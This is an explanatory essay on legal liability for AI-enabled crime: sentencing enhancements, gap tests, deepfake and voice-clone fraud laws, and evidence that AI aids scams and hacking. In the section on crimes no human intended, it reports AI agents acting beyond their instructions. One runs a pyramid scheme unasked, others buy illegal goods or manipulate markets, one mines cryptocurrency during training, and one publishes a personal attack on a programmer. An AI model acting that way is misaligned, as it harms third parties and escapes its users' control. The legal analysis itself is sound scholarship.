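# Technology-specific and technology-neutral liability for AI-enabled wrongdoing

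## The two approaches and the law behind them

Technology-neutral and technology-specific liability are two ways for the law to deal with people who use artificial intelligence (AI) to commit crimes or civil wrongs. A technology-neutral rule defines the wrong by conduct, intent or harm, and applies whatever tool the wrongdoer used. A technology-specific rule applies, or applies more severely, because the wrongdoer used a named technology. The ordinary law of fraud is neutral because it covers a lie told by letter, by telephone or in a synthetic voice. A statute adding two years to any fraud sentence where the fraudster used AI would be specific. Lawmakers and scholars disagree about which approach suits AI-enabled wrongdoing. The choice comes up in both criminal law, where the state punishes, and tort law, where victims sue for compensation.

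### Crimes and sentences

To convict someone, a prosecutor generally has to prove a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind (*mens rea*). *Components of Federal Criminal Law* (2024), a Congressional Research Service guide for the US Congress, uses theft as an example. The drafter of a theft statute must decide which takings of which goods count, whether the thief must intend the theft or carelessness is enough, and how far the penalty should rise with the value taken. For a small class of "strict liability" offences, the state of mind does not matter. These offences mostly concern dangerous items such as explosives and toxic substances. *Mental States in Criminal Law*, also from the Congressional Research Service, gives the rationale that people who own such items should expect them to be regulated.

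The law can take harm into account when defining an offence or when setting the sentence. Murder, for example, requires a death. US federal wire fraud, the usual charge for a swindle carried out by phone or internet, requires a scheme to defraud and an intent to defraud, but the scheme doesn't have to earn anything. The amount of money lost does greatly affect the sentence.

The statute sets the limits of a sentence (for wire fraud, normally a maximum of 20 years), and the judge chooses within them. In the US federal courts, the judge starts from the sentencing guidelines, which *How Harsher Penalties For AI Crimes May Work In Practice* (VonCannon, 2024) explains from a former prosecutor's standpoint. Each crime has a base offence level. Features of the case, such as the loss or the defendant's role, add levels, and the total, combined with the defendant's criminal record, gives a range in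 months. That range has been advisory since the Supreme Court's 2005 decision in *United States v. Booker*. Judges must calculate it, but they may go above or below it after weighing factors such as the seriousness of the crime and the need to deter others.

Rules that increase a sentence differ in how much discretion they leave the judge. If a fraudster targets confused elderly people, the law might treat that as an aggravating factor, a circumstance that allows or requires a court to impose a heavier sentence for the same offence, and let the judge decide how much weight to give it. It might instead create an enhancement, an aggravating factor whose effect the rule fixes in advance. The federal sentencing guidelines do this, adding two levels if the offender knew or should have known that a victim was unusually vulnerable. Or the legislature might set a mandatory minimum, a prison term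 below which the judge may not go. A judge who thinks a guideline enhancement makes the sentence too harsh can depart from the guidelines, but must impose at least a statutory mandatory minimum unless a narrow exception applies.

### Civil wrongs

Tort is the law of civil wrongs. The injured person, rather than the state, brings the claim and has to show only that it is more likely than not to be true. The usual remedy is money to compensate for the loss. Some acts, such as fraud, are both crimes and torts.

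Under the tort of negligence, a person who fails to take reasonable care against a foreseeable risk must pay for the resulting harm. Product liability makes manufacturers answer for defects in a product's manufacture, design or warnings. It began as "strict" liability, which required little or no proof of carelessness. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, points out that it has since moved back towards negligence for designs and warnings, where the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design existed or that the warning was inadequate. Punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish and deter especially bad conduct, are tort law's closest equivalent to a sentence enhancement.

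### A scale of legal forms

Liability rules range from technology-neutral to technology-specific. A good way to place a proposal on that range is to ask what a prosecutor would have to prove about the technology.

An *ordinary offence* has no element concerning AI, which appears only in the evidence of how the defendant committed it. Courts can stretch old offences a long way. Leenes, a Dutch scholar of law and technology, recounts how the Supreme Court of the Netherlands held that a person could steal electricity. The court reasoned that the theft provision protects an owner's assets, and that electricity is an asset because people can control, transfer and accumulate it. But the argument had to go to the country's highest court, and judges have good reason to be wary of stretching criminal statutes, because people should be able to find out in advance what is a crime.

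A *neutral aggravating factor* raises the sentence for a feature that often accompanies AI use, without naming AI. The main American example is the guideline enhancement for "sophisticated means", which covers especially complex execution or concealment. It adds two offense levels and, if the result is below 12, raises it to 12. VonCannon applied it to a real fraud in Hong Kong, in which employees sent more than $25 million to scammers after a video meeting with deepfakes (convincing AI-made likenesses) of their finance chief and other colleagues. Under the guidelines at the time, the enhancement raised the sentencing range from 78–97 months to 97–121, about a quarter longer. VonCannon attributes the whole increase to the use of AI. That assumes a court would accept the deepfakes as sophisticated, which is plausible for a staged meeting of fake executives but much less obvious for a tool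 that anyone can use in five minutes.

An *AI-specific aggravating factor* removes that argument. If the prosecutor proves the underlying crime and the use of AI, the sentence goes up whether or not the AI made the crime more complex or harmful. The federal guidelines contained no such provision when VonCannon wrote. A month earlier, the US Justice Department had compared AI with a gun and said its prosecutors might seek stiffer sentences.

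An *AI-specific offence* goes further and makes the technology part of the definition of the crime. The nearest European example is Directive 2024/1385, which obliges EU member states to criminalise non-consensual sexual deepfakes, conduct that many national codes did not cover. Fedorczyk argues in *The EU approach to non-consensual sexual deepfakes* that such a crime is justified because the injury to the victim's dignity and autonomy is real even though the image is fake, and because criminal law can change attitudes as well as punish. But AI can be the reason for a new offence without being an element of it. The directive covers material "making it appear as though" a person is engaged in sexually explicit activities, which includes images forged with ordinary photo-editing software.

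A *ban on the tool* is at the far end of the range. It makes it a crime to make, supply or possess the tool, even if there is no victim. Some computer-crime statutes include limited bans on hacking tools. A ban on voice cloning would apply to a fraudster who hasn't yet made a call, but also to a patient who wants to preserve a voice they are losing to illness.

### Neutral wording and neutral effect

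Most scholarship on technology neutrality is about telecommunications, electronic signatures and copyright. Lawmakers tend to treat neutrality as self-evidently good. Reed (2007), in *Taking Sides on Technology Neutrality*, objected that its supporters were using the term in several different senses and asked whether it achieved what they wanted.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, separates the aim of not discriminating between technologies without good reason from the aim of writing law that lasts. Her example is a rule that every car must have ABS brakes, which excludes other brakes that work equally well. Requiring a stopping distance instead solves that problem, but the new rule becomes outdated if someone builds a slow-stopping car that bounces harmlessly off whatever it hits. Drafters can keep making the rule more general until it becomes a duty to act so as to preserve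 human life. No invention will make that duty outdated, but it gives car makers no guidance. Koops (2006), in *Should ICT Regulation Be Technology-Neutral?*, treats this as a trade-off between durability and legal certainty, and recommends that legislators mix abstract and concrete rules and evaluate the mixture periodically. Certainty presumably deserves more weight in criminal law than in telecoms, because a vague criminal rule can send someone to prison.

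A rule can also be neutral in its wording but unequal in its effects. Craig (2016), in *Technological Neutrality*, calls the mechanical application of old words to new tools "technology blindness" and contrasts it with asking whether the law has an equivalent effect on equivalent activities. In one of her cases, the Supreme Court of Canada declined to judge the fairness of free song previews on music sites by the total number streamed, because digital services deal in large numbers and that test would have put them at a disadvantage without mentioning them. Kamecke and Koerber (2008) make the same point about telecoms regulation, arguing that one cannot tell whether a policy is neutral without analysing its economic effects. Conversely, a technology-specific rule can be more even-handed than a neutral one. Bennett Moses, for example, thinks it arguably right to restrict junk faxes more than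 junk email, because the costs differ.

Technology-neutral sentencing law can affect AI users differently even if its wording never mentions AI. The federal fraud guideline ties the offence level largely to the money lost, using the same loss table whatever means the fraudster used. If AI lets one person take more money from more people, AI users already get longer sentences under that table. The guideline's increase for "sophisticated means" could have the opposite effect, because the easier a tool becomes to use, the harder it is to call its use sophisticated.

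The sharpest critic of neutral drafting is Greenberg, in *Rethinking Technology Neutrality* (2016). Linford (2016), in *Improving Technology Neutrality through Compulsory Licensing*, sets out his four objections:

- **Prediction:** legislators cannot foresee what it will cost to apply an old rule to a new technology.
- **Penumbra:** broad wording leaves a wide zone of doubt, and lawmakers who believe a statute is future-proof do not come back to repair it.
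- **Perspective:** cases turn on whether judges look at the inside of a machine or at what it produces.
- **Pretense:** "neutrality" tends to protect established businesses against newcomers.

Greenberg would write laws for known technologies and leave new ones to courts and agencies. Linford agrees with most of Greenberg's account of the problem but argues that listing technologies replaces one unclear boundary with many.

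Not all of these concerns apply to criminal law. The worry about doubtful boundaries applies with some force, since a penalty for "using AI" must define what counts as using it. There is little reason to worry about newcomers, because the law has no duty to keep competition between methods of fraud fair. Greenberg's remedy also faces a constitutional limit in the United States. According to the Congressional Research Service, Congress may let the executive fill in the details of an offence but must set the authorised penalties itself.

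### A voice-cloning fraud

In a hypothetical case, a person rents a voice-cloning service, uses a chatbot to help with the deception, and takes $1.8 million from 12 victims by impersonating their relatives over the phone. Do and Selvadurai (2025), in *Future Crime*, would call this cyber-enabled crime, an old offence that technology has expanded, as opposed to cyber-dependent crime such as ransomware, which cannot exist without computers.

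A supporter of technology-neutral law would charge the caller with fraud and base the sentence on the $1.8 million, the number of victims and the cruelty of the deceit, as if the caller were a skilled mimic. A supporter of technology-specific law would want additional liability. They would argue that most people rely on recognizing a relative's voice on the phone, which cloning defeats, and that the software lets someone with no talent for mimicry imitate voices as often as they like.

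Dickinson makes the fullest recent case for technology-neutral liability. "Fraud is still fraud", he writes, and it matters "not in the least" whether a robber uses a sword or a 3D-printed gun, because the wrong lies in the fear and the loss. This is a convincing account of when someone has committed a wrong, but it is much less helpful for deciding how severely to punish them, since criminal law has long treated armed robbery as worse than unarmed robbery. His stronger argument is that technology-specific statutes cover conduct done one way, miss nearly identical conduct done another way, and then go out of date. Do and Selvadurai make the same criticism of the technology-specific wording of existing cybercrime laws, although unlike Dickinson they want new cybercrime legislation.

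Crootof and Ard (2021), in *Structuring Techlaw*, divide the possible responses to a new technology into extending existing law, creating new law and reassessing the whole regime. For AI-enabled wrongdoing the choice breaks down into smaller decisions, and the order matters:

1. Does existing law already cover the conduct? If it does not, an enhancement is no help, because it needs a conviction to attach to.
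2. Does the use of AI make the wrong worse, and if so, is that always true or only in some cases?
3. Which form on the scale should the response take?
4. Which words should trigger it, given that spam filters, phone cameras and word processors now contain AI as well?
5. How large should the increase be, and does the sentence already reflect the same harm under another heading, such as the loss?
6. What will the rule do in practice to would-be offenders, to people who use the same tools lawfully, and to the developers who build them?
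7. When should the legislature look at the rule again, once AI is part of most crimes because it is part of most things?

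## Does existing law already cover the conduct?

Before creating a new offence, a legislature can check for a gap in four steps:

1. Describe the conduct without naming the technology.
2. List the offences that might reach it.
3. Go through what a prosecutor would have to prove for each offence (its elements) and look for any that fail.
4. If every offence on the list fails, ask whether changing one definition would repair one of them.

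If an existing offence fully covers the conduct, there is no gap, and any argument for treating AI differently has to be about sentencing. If changing a definition would close the gap, the legislature can do just that. A new offence is worth creating only when existing law does not recognise the wrong at all. American and British lawmakers worked through similar questions about computers in the 1970s and 1980s, usually after prosecutors had lost a case.

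### Computer time and other people's passwords

In 1974 an investigator at Virginia Polytechnic Institute caught Charles Lund, a doctoral student in statistics, running his dissertation work on the university's computer and charging it to other people's accounts. Lund's adviser had neglected to arrange an account for him. The director of the computer centre estimated that Lund had used as much as $26,384 of computer time. A trial court convicted him of grand larceny and gave him a suspended two-year sentence.

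The Supreme Court of Virginia, in *Lund v. Commonwealth* (1977), threw out the grand larceny conviction. The offense covered "goods and chattels", and the court, which had to read criminal statutes narrowly, held that computer time was neither. Lund had also obtained printouts, which were goods, but the offense required goods worth at least $100, and the director had testified that the printouts were worth about as much as scrap paper. The court refused to value them by what they had cost to produce, as the prosecution wanted.

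The gap in the law that Lund's case exposed extended beyond computers. The court relied on a 1927 New York decision that it was not larceny to process wool on someone else's spinning machinery without permission. It also noted that New York, New Jersey and California had already amended their codes to make it a crime to obtain services by false pretences. Those amendments were technology-neutral, since they would cover the use of a computer or a spinning mill, or a service such as a haircut. Virginia's legislature was more specific. According to Virginia CLE's practice manual *Virginia Business Torts* (2019), it passed a statute in 1978 that made computer time and services property, then replaced that statute with a full Computer Crimes Act in 1984. The Dutch judges who decided that a person could steal electricity had closed a similar gap themselves, but Lund's case shows that legislators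 cannot count on judges to do so.

British prosecutors had a harder case against Stephen Gold and Robert Schifreen, who from October 1984 used other people's identification numbers and passwords to get into Prestel, British Telecom's online information service. They read information they had not paid for, altered stored data and ran up charges on customers' accounts, mostly to show that they could. Prosecutors charged them with forgery, which required making a "false instrument". The Forgery and Counterfeiting Act 1981 was fairly modern, and its definition of an instrument included any disc, tape or other device on which information is "recorded or stored" electronically. But the prosecution had still not identified the device when it finished presenting its evidence, and the trial judge had to ask what the false instrument was supposed to be.

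By the time the case reached the House of Lords, in *Regina v Gold and Schifreen* (1988), the prosecution argued that the forged instrument was a small area of Prestel's own memory while it briefly held the number and password for checking. The Lords rejected this because recording or storing something means keeping it for an appreciable time in order to retrieve it later, and Prestel's computer erased the details as soon as it had checked them. The Court of Appeal had also found that the same piece of memory seemed to be both the forged instrument and the machine it deceived. Both courts called the prosecution a "Procrustean attempt" to force the facts into an Act that did not fit them.

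In November 1987, Alex Carlile, a member of parliament, asked whether the government would amend the Act's definition of an instrument to cover hacking (Hansard, 1987). That would have dealt with the words "recorded or stored", but not obviously with the second difficulty. It would also have classed hacking as a kind of forgery, which it isn't. In the Court of Appeal's view, the two men had dishonestly got into a databank by a trick, which was not a crime in English law.

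Parliament made unauthorised access to a computer an offence in the Computer Misuse Act 1990. As originally enacted, the Act also contained more serious offences for people who intended to commit a further crime or who altered data. It leaves "computer" undefined, which avoids another list of specific media such as discs and tapes. The US Congress had already passed a statute in 1984, which mainly protected national security information, financial records and government computers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986 added offences of computer fraud, damage to data and trafficking in passwords. Congress excluded from the 1986 fraud offence anyone who obtained nothing except the use of the computer, so that offence would not have covered Lund's conduct either. These statutes filled a real gap in the law on unauthorised access, but their breadth later caused trouble for security researchers.

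### The law of the horse

In *Cyberspace and the Law of the Horse* (1996), the US appeals judge Frank Easterbrook argued against the separate law of cyberspace that some legal scholars wanted. He compared it to a course on "the law of the horse". Many court cases involve people selling horses, racing them or being kicked by them, but such a course would be shallow because the principles that decide those cases come from contract, tort and other general subjects. He added that legislators often make mistakes, especially when a technology is changing fast, and recommended clear general rules that let people make their own arrangements.

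Lawrence Lessig, a law professor, replied in *The Law of the Horse* (1999) that law is only one of the things that control behaviour, alongside social norms, prices and "architecture", by which he meant the physical or technical design of a place. A child in a shop cannot easily hide their age, so a ban on selling pornography to children more or less works there. The ban depends on the seller being able to see the customer, so it worked less well on the internet of the 1990s, where the seller could not.

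Both essays help with the gap test, though neither is mainly about crime. Easterbrook gives a good reason to put the burden of proof on whoever wants a new statute. Lessig's argument suggests looking for gaps in rules that worked because something used to be difficult. Sexual deepfakes fit that description well. Voice cloning fits it only partly because, although it has removed a practical protection against fraud, the definition of fraud never depended on mimicry being hard.

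### Voice-clone fraud

The caller who cloned the voices of victims' relatives got money by pretending to be someone else. A prosecutor could prove every element of federal wire fraud, including the use of interstate communications, without mentioning AI.

A second federal offence probably applies. The aggravated identity theft statute adds two years in prison when someone uses another person's "means of identification" to commit certain felonies, including wire fraud. That term covers names and voice prints. A defence lawyer could dispute whether a cloned voice is a voice print, but the caller presumably used the relatives' names too. So federal law can already punish the impersonation separately from the loss, whether the impersonator used software or mimicked the voices unaided.

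A cloned voice that fools a bank's voice-recognition system is a harder case, because no human may have believed the lie. English law used to have trouble with the deception of machines, until the Fraud Act 2006 provided that a person can make a false representation to a system or device, with or without human involvement. That one definition covers cloned voices, although its drafters were thinking of things like card readers, so a special offence of voice-clone fraud would not criminalise anything new.

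### Sexual deepfakes of adults

Italian criminal law had a gap for deepfake pornography of adults. Since 2019, article 612-ter of the criminal code has punished people who share, without the consent of the person shown, sexually explicit images that were meant to stay private. Someone who fabricates a sexual picture of a colleague has not shared a private image, because no such image existed. Negri, in *New anti-deep fake law*, explains that article 612-ter therefore gave adult victims no protection, whereas Italian law already covered virtual images of minors.

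In October 2025 Italy created an offence, article 612-quater, punishable by one to five years in prison. It applies to anyone who causes unjust harm to a person by spreading, without that person's consent, images, videos or voices that AI has falsified or altered and that could mislead people into thinking they are genuine. In most cases the victim must file a complaint before prosecutors can act.

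Italy could probably have amended the old offence instead. In England and Wales, the Online Safety Act 2023 created an offence of sharing intimate images that covers a photograph or film which "shows, or appears to show" someone in an intimate state. That wording includes deepfakes, whatever software produced them.

The Italian offence is broader in one respect, since it also covers non-sexual fakes such as a fake speech or voice message. It closes the gap for typical sexual deepfakes, but its wording excludes two other kinds of sexual fake: images made with ordinary editing software and no AI, and deepfakes that their makers openly label as fake, which are unlikely to mislead anyone. If Fedorczyk is right that the injury is to the victim's dignity and autonomy, a label does little to reduce it. Prosecutors might try defamation in such cases, as they could before 2025, but defamation protects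 reputation, and a viewer who knows that an image is fake may think no worse of the victim.

### Crimes that no human intended

*A Criminology of Machines* (Campedelli, 2025) describes how Hayward and Maas divide AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. Voice-clone fraud and deepfakes are crimes with AI, in which a person uses AI as a tool. In a crime by AI, an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal through many steps with little supervision) does something illegal that no human told it to do. Campedelli's examples include an agent that bought illegal goods online and experiments in which trading agents manipulated markets. In an opinion quoted by Negri on Italy's AI law, the country's judicial council warned that people might let an AI agent choose which offence to commit, which would make it hard to prove anyone's state of mind.

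The most detailed attempt to find the gap is by Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*. In Krook's first scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up a pyramid scheme and hires freelancers online to register the company and run the meetings. The user, who wanted nothing illegal, is shocked. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, the agent is not a legal person, and the freelancers are guilty only if they knew what they were helping with. Krook works through four more scenarios, mainly under English law, and reaches these verdicts on who would be criminally liable:

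| Scenario | User | AI agent | Developer | Hired humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits a crime the user never asked for | No | No | No | If they knew |
| The user tells the agent to commit a crime | Yes | No | Possibly, if negligent | If they knew |
| Nobody can identify the user | No | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
| A group of users prompts the agent | Depends on intent | No | Unlikely | If they knew |
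| The user sets up a team of agents | Depends on intent | No | Very unlikely | If they knew |

Krook counts 1 of the 20 outcomes as clear liability, 10 as conditional and 9 as no liability, and concludes that criminal law needs reform. The individual verdicts are 1 yes, 8 conditional, 8 no and 3 "unlikely" or "very unlikely". These match Krook's totals only if "unlikely" counts as conditional and "very unlikely" as no.

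The larger problem is that most of the eight "no" outcomes don't show a gap in the law. Five are for the AI agent, which should no more be counted as a party escaping liability than a burglar's crowbar. A sixth is for a user whom the police cannot identify, a detection problem that also arises in ordinary burglaries. That leaves the user and the developer in the first scenario. The conditional outcomes aren't gaps either, since a getaway driver's guilt also depends on what the driver knew. The count therefore greatly overstates the gap, but a gap does exist when an agent does something illegal, nobody behind it had a guilty state of mind, and any humans it hired didn't know what was going on. A team of agents makes this more likely, because each step takes the act further from anything the user asked for.

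Old doctrine works well when someone behind the agent does have criminal intent. Krook recounts an English case in which a man gave his wife a poisoned apple and she innocently handed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child, because a person who commits a crime through an unwitting helper is as guilty as if they had done it themselves. A user who has an agent hire unwitting freelancers is in much the same position. The law is less clear if the user asks for one crime and the agent commits another. Krook says the user would be responsible for a further crime they foresaw as possible, but the UK Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *R v Jogee* (2016). Foresight is now only evidence of intent, so English law leaves a wider gap here than Krook describes.

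A user with no criminal purpose can still be criminally liable, because many offences require only recklessness. The Utah Code, in *Culpability Generally*, defines this as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk, to a degree that grossly departs from ordinary care. Someone who knows that an agent has broken the law to reach a target, and then gives it the same target again, comes close to that. More people are learning that agents can misbehave. Krook mentions an Alibaba agent that began mining cryptocurrency during its training, and another agent that published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code. But recklessness is not enough for fraud, which requires intent.

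Longer sentences for using AI do not close this gap, because there is nobody to sentence. The aggravating circumstances for AI use in Italy's AI law therefore do not address the judicial council's concern. Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired humans where the risk is common knowledge, along with new duties for developers. That seems harsh on the hired humans. In another of Krook's examples, an agent divides a terrorist plot into errands, such as buying a backpack or renting storage space, and the people who run them have no reason to suspect anything.

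A narrower reform would make it an offence to recklessly allow an automated system to cause certain serious harms. The offence would not have to mention AI and could apply equally to a conventional trading program. It would not cover cases where nobody knew of the risk. Krook regards this gap as unjust to the victim and bad for deterrence. But criminal law already allows the same result when a well-maintained machine kills someone, and leaves compensation to tort.

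### Laws against blaming the AI

Another worry is that defendants will blame the machine for their own wrongdoing. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his trip. In the civil case that followed, the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay about $812. The California Senate Rules Committee cited the case in *Artificial intelligence* (2025), its analysis of the bill AB 316, but acknowledged that there were no examples of such a defence succeeding.

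AB 316 became section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, in force since January 2026. It applies to civil claims against anyone who developed, modified or used an AI that allegedly caused harm, and prevents them from arguing that the AI caused the harm "autonomously". The technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared it would exclude relevant evidence. The final text addresses this concern by allowing defendants to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and other people's fault, and claimants still have to prove their case.

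Utah acted first, in 2024, when the Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* barred businesses accused of breaking consumer-protection law from defending themselves by showing that generative AI made the statement or carried out the act. The state moved this rule to a new chapter in 2025 without changing its substance. The 2024 act also added a section to the criminal code, under which a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI or intentionally prompt "or otherwise cause" the AI to commit it. StateScoop, in *Utah closes potential loophole on AI-aided crimes* (2024), presented this as a new form of responsibility. There was probably no loophole, since in Krook's analysis the user who tells an agent to commit a crime is the only person who is clearly liable.

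Kentucky may follow. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports that state representative Adrielle Camuel is introducing a bill to confirm that AI is not a person and that nobody can use it to avoid criminal liability.

Personhood matters because of how criminal law treats causation. If one person sets events in motion and a second person freely chooses to do the harm, courts will often hold that the second person's choice broke the chain of causation. A court that treated an AI agent as a second person could extend that rule to its user. The user would then have a defence that someone who uses a crowbar lacks, and the law would favour people who commit crimes with AI. Clauses of this kind name the technology to keep the ordinary rules in place. They are the opposite of an AI enhancement, which Utah also adopted in 2024 as an aggravating factor.

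The weakness of these provisions is in their drafting. A clause that stopped defendants from showing that they never intended the crime would go well beyond neutrality and turn ordinary offences into strict liability offences. Utah avoids this because its general rules on mental states still apply, and California avoids it in civil cases by preserving other defences. Listing specific technologies is also risky. Utah's criminal code has a nearly identical section about drones, and a defendant who used some other automated system could argue that the legislature left that system out on purpose. A sentence providing that the use of any tool or automated system is no defence would avoid that argument.

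### Signs of a wrong answer

If lawmakers try to fill a gap that doesn't exist, they create an offence that duplicates an old one. Prosecutors then have good reason to keep charging the old offence, because they know how to prove it and the new one gives the defence an extra element to dispute. The usual sign of duplication is that the new offence is rarely charged, even after years in force. That could also mean that the police can't catch offenders, so it helps to check whether people are being convicted of the same conduct under another offence. A duplicate can do harm even if it never reaches a jury, because prosecutors can threaten to add it as a second count in plea negotiations.

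If lawmakers miss a gap, defendants go free even though nobody disputes what they did. Lund admitted using the computer, and the appeal judges in the Prestel case had no doubt that Gold and Schifreen had broken in. Reported cases probably understate the problem, because prosecutors tend to drop cases they expect to lose. Complaints that the police close for lack of a matching offence are better early evidence, and a legislature that looks at them need not wait for an appeal court to expose the gap. Gold and Schifreen began logging in to Prestel in October 1984, almost six years before the offence that would have covered them came into force in August 1990.

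## Does using AI make a crime worse?

In a speech at Oxford in February 2024 (*Deputy Attorney General Lisa O. Monaco Delivers Remarks*), Lisa Monaco, then the second-ranking official in the US Justice Department, compared AI with a firearm. She said that courts punish crimes committed with guns more severely because guns "enhance danger", and that AI can enhance danger too. Prosecutors would seek stiffer sentences, where they could, for offences "made significantly more dangerous by the misuse of AI". The department would ask for reform if existing sentencing enhancements proved inadequate, and it later made that request to the US Sentencing Commission.

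Most of what Monaco said about the law was technology-neutral. She cited Easterbrook's "law of the horse" with approval and said that identity theft using AI "is still identity theft". AI would matter only at sentencing, and only if it had made the crime significantly more dangerous. In the Daily Journal's *Federal prosecutors to seek tougher penalties for AI-enabled crimes* (2024), the law professor and former prosecutor Laurie Levenson took Monaco's comparison of AI to a gun to mean only that people who cause severe harm with a device can face additional consequences, not that the two are equivalent. On that reading, the harm justifies the extra punishment, and the type of device hardly matters.

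Supporters of heavier penalties for crimes committed with AI can give four reasons: using AI lets offenders do more harm, makes crimes easier to commit, makes offenders harder to catch, and shows that they are more to blame. The evidence is stronger for some of these reasons than for others, and the arguments about ease and blame weaken each other.

### What a gun adds

A robber who carries a gun puts everyone in the shop at risk of death. The amount stolen doesn't reflect that risk, since an armed robber who never fires may take the same $500 as an unarmed one. A heavier sentence for carrying the gun therefore punishes a risk that the rest of the sentence doesn't cover.

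AI mostly helps offenders reach more people and avoid detection. The caller who cloned relatives' voices did the same kind of harm as any other phone fraudster, though perhaps more of it, and judges already base fraud sentences largely on the amount of money involved. The comparison with a gun works better for people who nearly became victims. If the caller's software also rang 3,000 people who hung up, those people were in some danger of losing their savings, much as the shop's customers were in danger from the gun. But US federal judges can already count the loss a fraudster intended, as well as the loss that occurred, when sentencing.

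A court can also infer more from the presence of a gun than from the presence of AI. Guns have lawful uses, but few people carry a loaded gun during a robbery for an unrelated lawful purpose. AI has far more lawful uses. It is already built into a fraudster's phone and email, and the fraudster may have used a chatbot only to correct spelling.

### More harm and more victims

The FBI counted AI-related complaints separately for the first time in its report on internet crime in 2025. KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026) gives the count as 22,364, with losses of $893 million. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) puts losses from all internet crime at $20.877 billion, across more than a million complaints. AI-related complaints therefore accounted for about 4% of the losses and averaged about $40,000 each, roughly twice the overall average.

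The mix of crimes could explain that result, so it may not show that AI makes fraud worse. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million of the AI losses came from investment scams, which tend to involve large sums with or without AI. The count also leaves out cases where the victim never realised that AI was involved, and the FBI acknowledged that the true figures could be higher.

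*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that compared an AI agent with a human at the same type of crime. This was romance baiting, in which scammers build an online relationship over weeks and then steer the victim into a fake investment. For seven days, 22 volunteers exchanged text messages with both partners, without knowing that one was an AI. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app, and 46% did so for the AI, compared with 18% for the human. The volunteers also reported trusting the AI more.

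This supports the argument from harm, because the same approach worked on more people. But the study had only 22 volunteers, so the difference is about ten people against four, and the two partners recommended different apps. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that real scammers, who have months of practice, would probably do better.

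The evidence on hacking is stronger. For *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recruited 40 people for a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break into a system and find its weaknesses. The researchers paired participants by experience and gave everyone eight hours to attack identical copies of a network. One person in each pair could use an AI coding agent. The researchers scored the weaknesses each person found by severity, and those with AI averaged 65.95 points, compared with 26.75 for those without. Of the AI users, 65% found weaknesses in the internal part of the network, compared with 15% of the others. The highest score, 158, went to someone working without AI, so the tool helped the typical attacker much more than the best one.

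AI probably increases the harm in some crimes, but adding a sentence enhancement for AI use risks double counting, which is raising a sentence twice for the same feature of a crime. If a cloned voice helps a fraudster steal more money, the sentence already reflects the larger loss, and an AI enhancement would raise it again for that loss. The same problem arises in hacking cases. Granick found in *Faking It* that sentences under the federal computer-crime statute depended heavily on economic loss, especially the cost of investigating the incident and restoring the system.

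Granick also objected that a focus on money leaves out damage that is hard to price. The argument from harm is most persuasive for this kind of damage. A mother who has sent her savings to a scammer using a clone of her daughter's voice may stop trusting her daughter's real calls, and no loss table covers that. But a judge could consider that injury directly, and it would be just as real if the scammer had imitated the voice without AI.

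### Cheaper crime

The best case for punishing a crime more heavily because technology made it easier comes from the early years of the internet. In *Criminal law in cyberspace* (2001), Katyal compares bank robbery with computer theft. Bank robbers have to hire lookouts, get weapons and inside knowledge, and split the proceeds five or six ways. A computer thief can take the same sum alone at a desk. The costs of robbery had kept some people out of crime, and the computer removed those costs. Katyal argues that the law should restore them by steering criminals towards more expensive methods, a principle he calls "cost deterrence".

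Banning a tool is one way to deter its use in crime, but a ban also takes the tool away from lawful users. Katyal's example was encryption, which protects private messages but also helps terrorists. He preferred sentencing enhancements because they apply only to people who use the tool for crime.

Several findings suggest that AI makes crime cheaper. Gressel and colleagues also interviewed 145 people who had worked in scam operations. They found that in one division of about 300 people, 87% of the staff did the scripted early conversations that AI could take over. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) describes an earlier study of 9,000 people at a large university, in which targeted phishing emails written by AI worked as well as those written by communications professionals. This is evidence that AI makes phishing easier to commit rather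 than more harmful, since each email was no more effective but nobody had to hire a professional to write it.

Findings on whether AI helps less skilled people hack changed within months. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, in which 157 participants attempted cybersecurity challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. AI gave them no statistically significant help. By June, *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) had reported tests of agents available in April and concluded that people without special expertise could now use AI for cyberattacks. The AI Security Institute estimated in February that the length of the cyber tasks leading models could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, according to Help Net Security's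 *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*.

By contrast, IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026) reports on a hacking contest in which experienced teams gained a lot from AI agents and less skilled teams did worse with them. Of the 1,078 teams, 120 used agents. However, the contest was not a randomised trial, and its results came out before Sperisen and colleagues tested the April agents. A legislature that wants to base a rule on how much easier AI makes a crime should use the newest evidence available and expect it to go out of date.

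Even if AI makes crime much cheaper, Katyal's argument has a weakness, because offenders pay for wages and equipment every time but serve a longer sentence only if convicted. Suppose AI saves a fraudster $50,000 in wages and the chance of conviction is 5%. To cancel out the saving, the extra punishment would have to feel as bad as losing $1 million.

Punishing one method more heavily can also push criminals towards a worse one. Scam syndicates rely on thousands of trafficked workers, and insiders told Gressel and colleagues that this labour was still cheaper than paying for AI through developers' interfaces. If AI becomes the cheaper option, an AI penalty that worked as Katyal intended would give syndicates a reason to keep using forced labour. The law would need to punish trafficking severely enough to outweigh that incentive.

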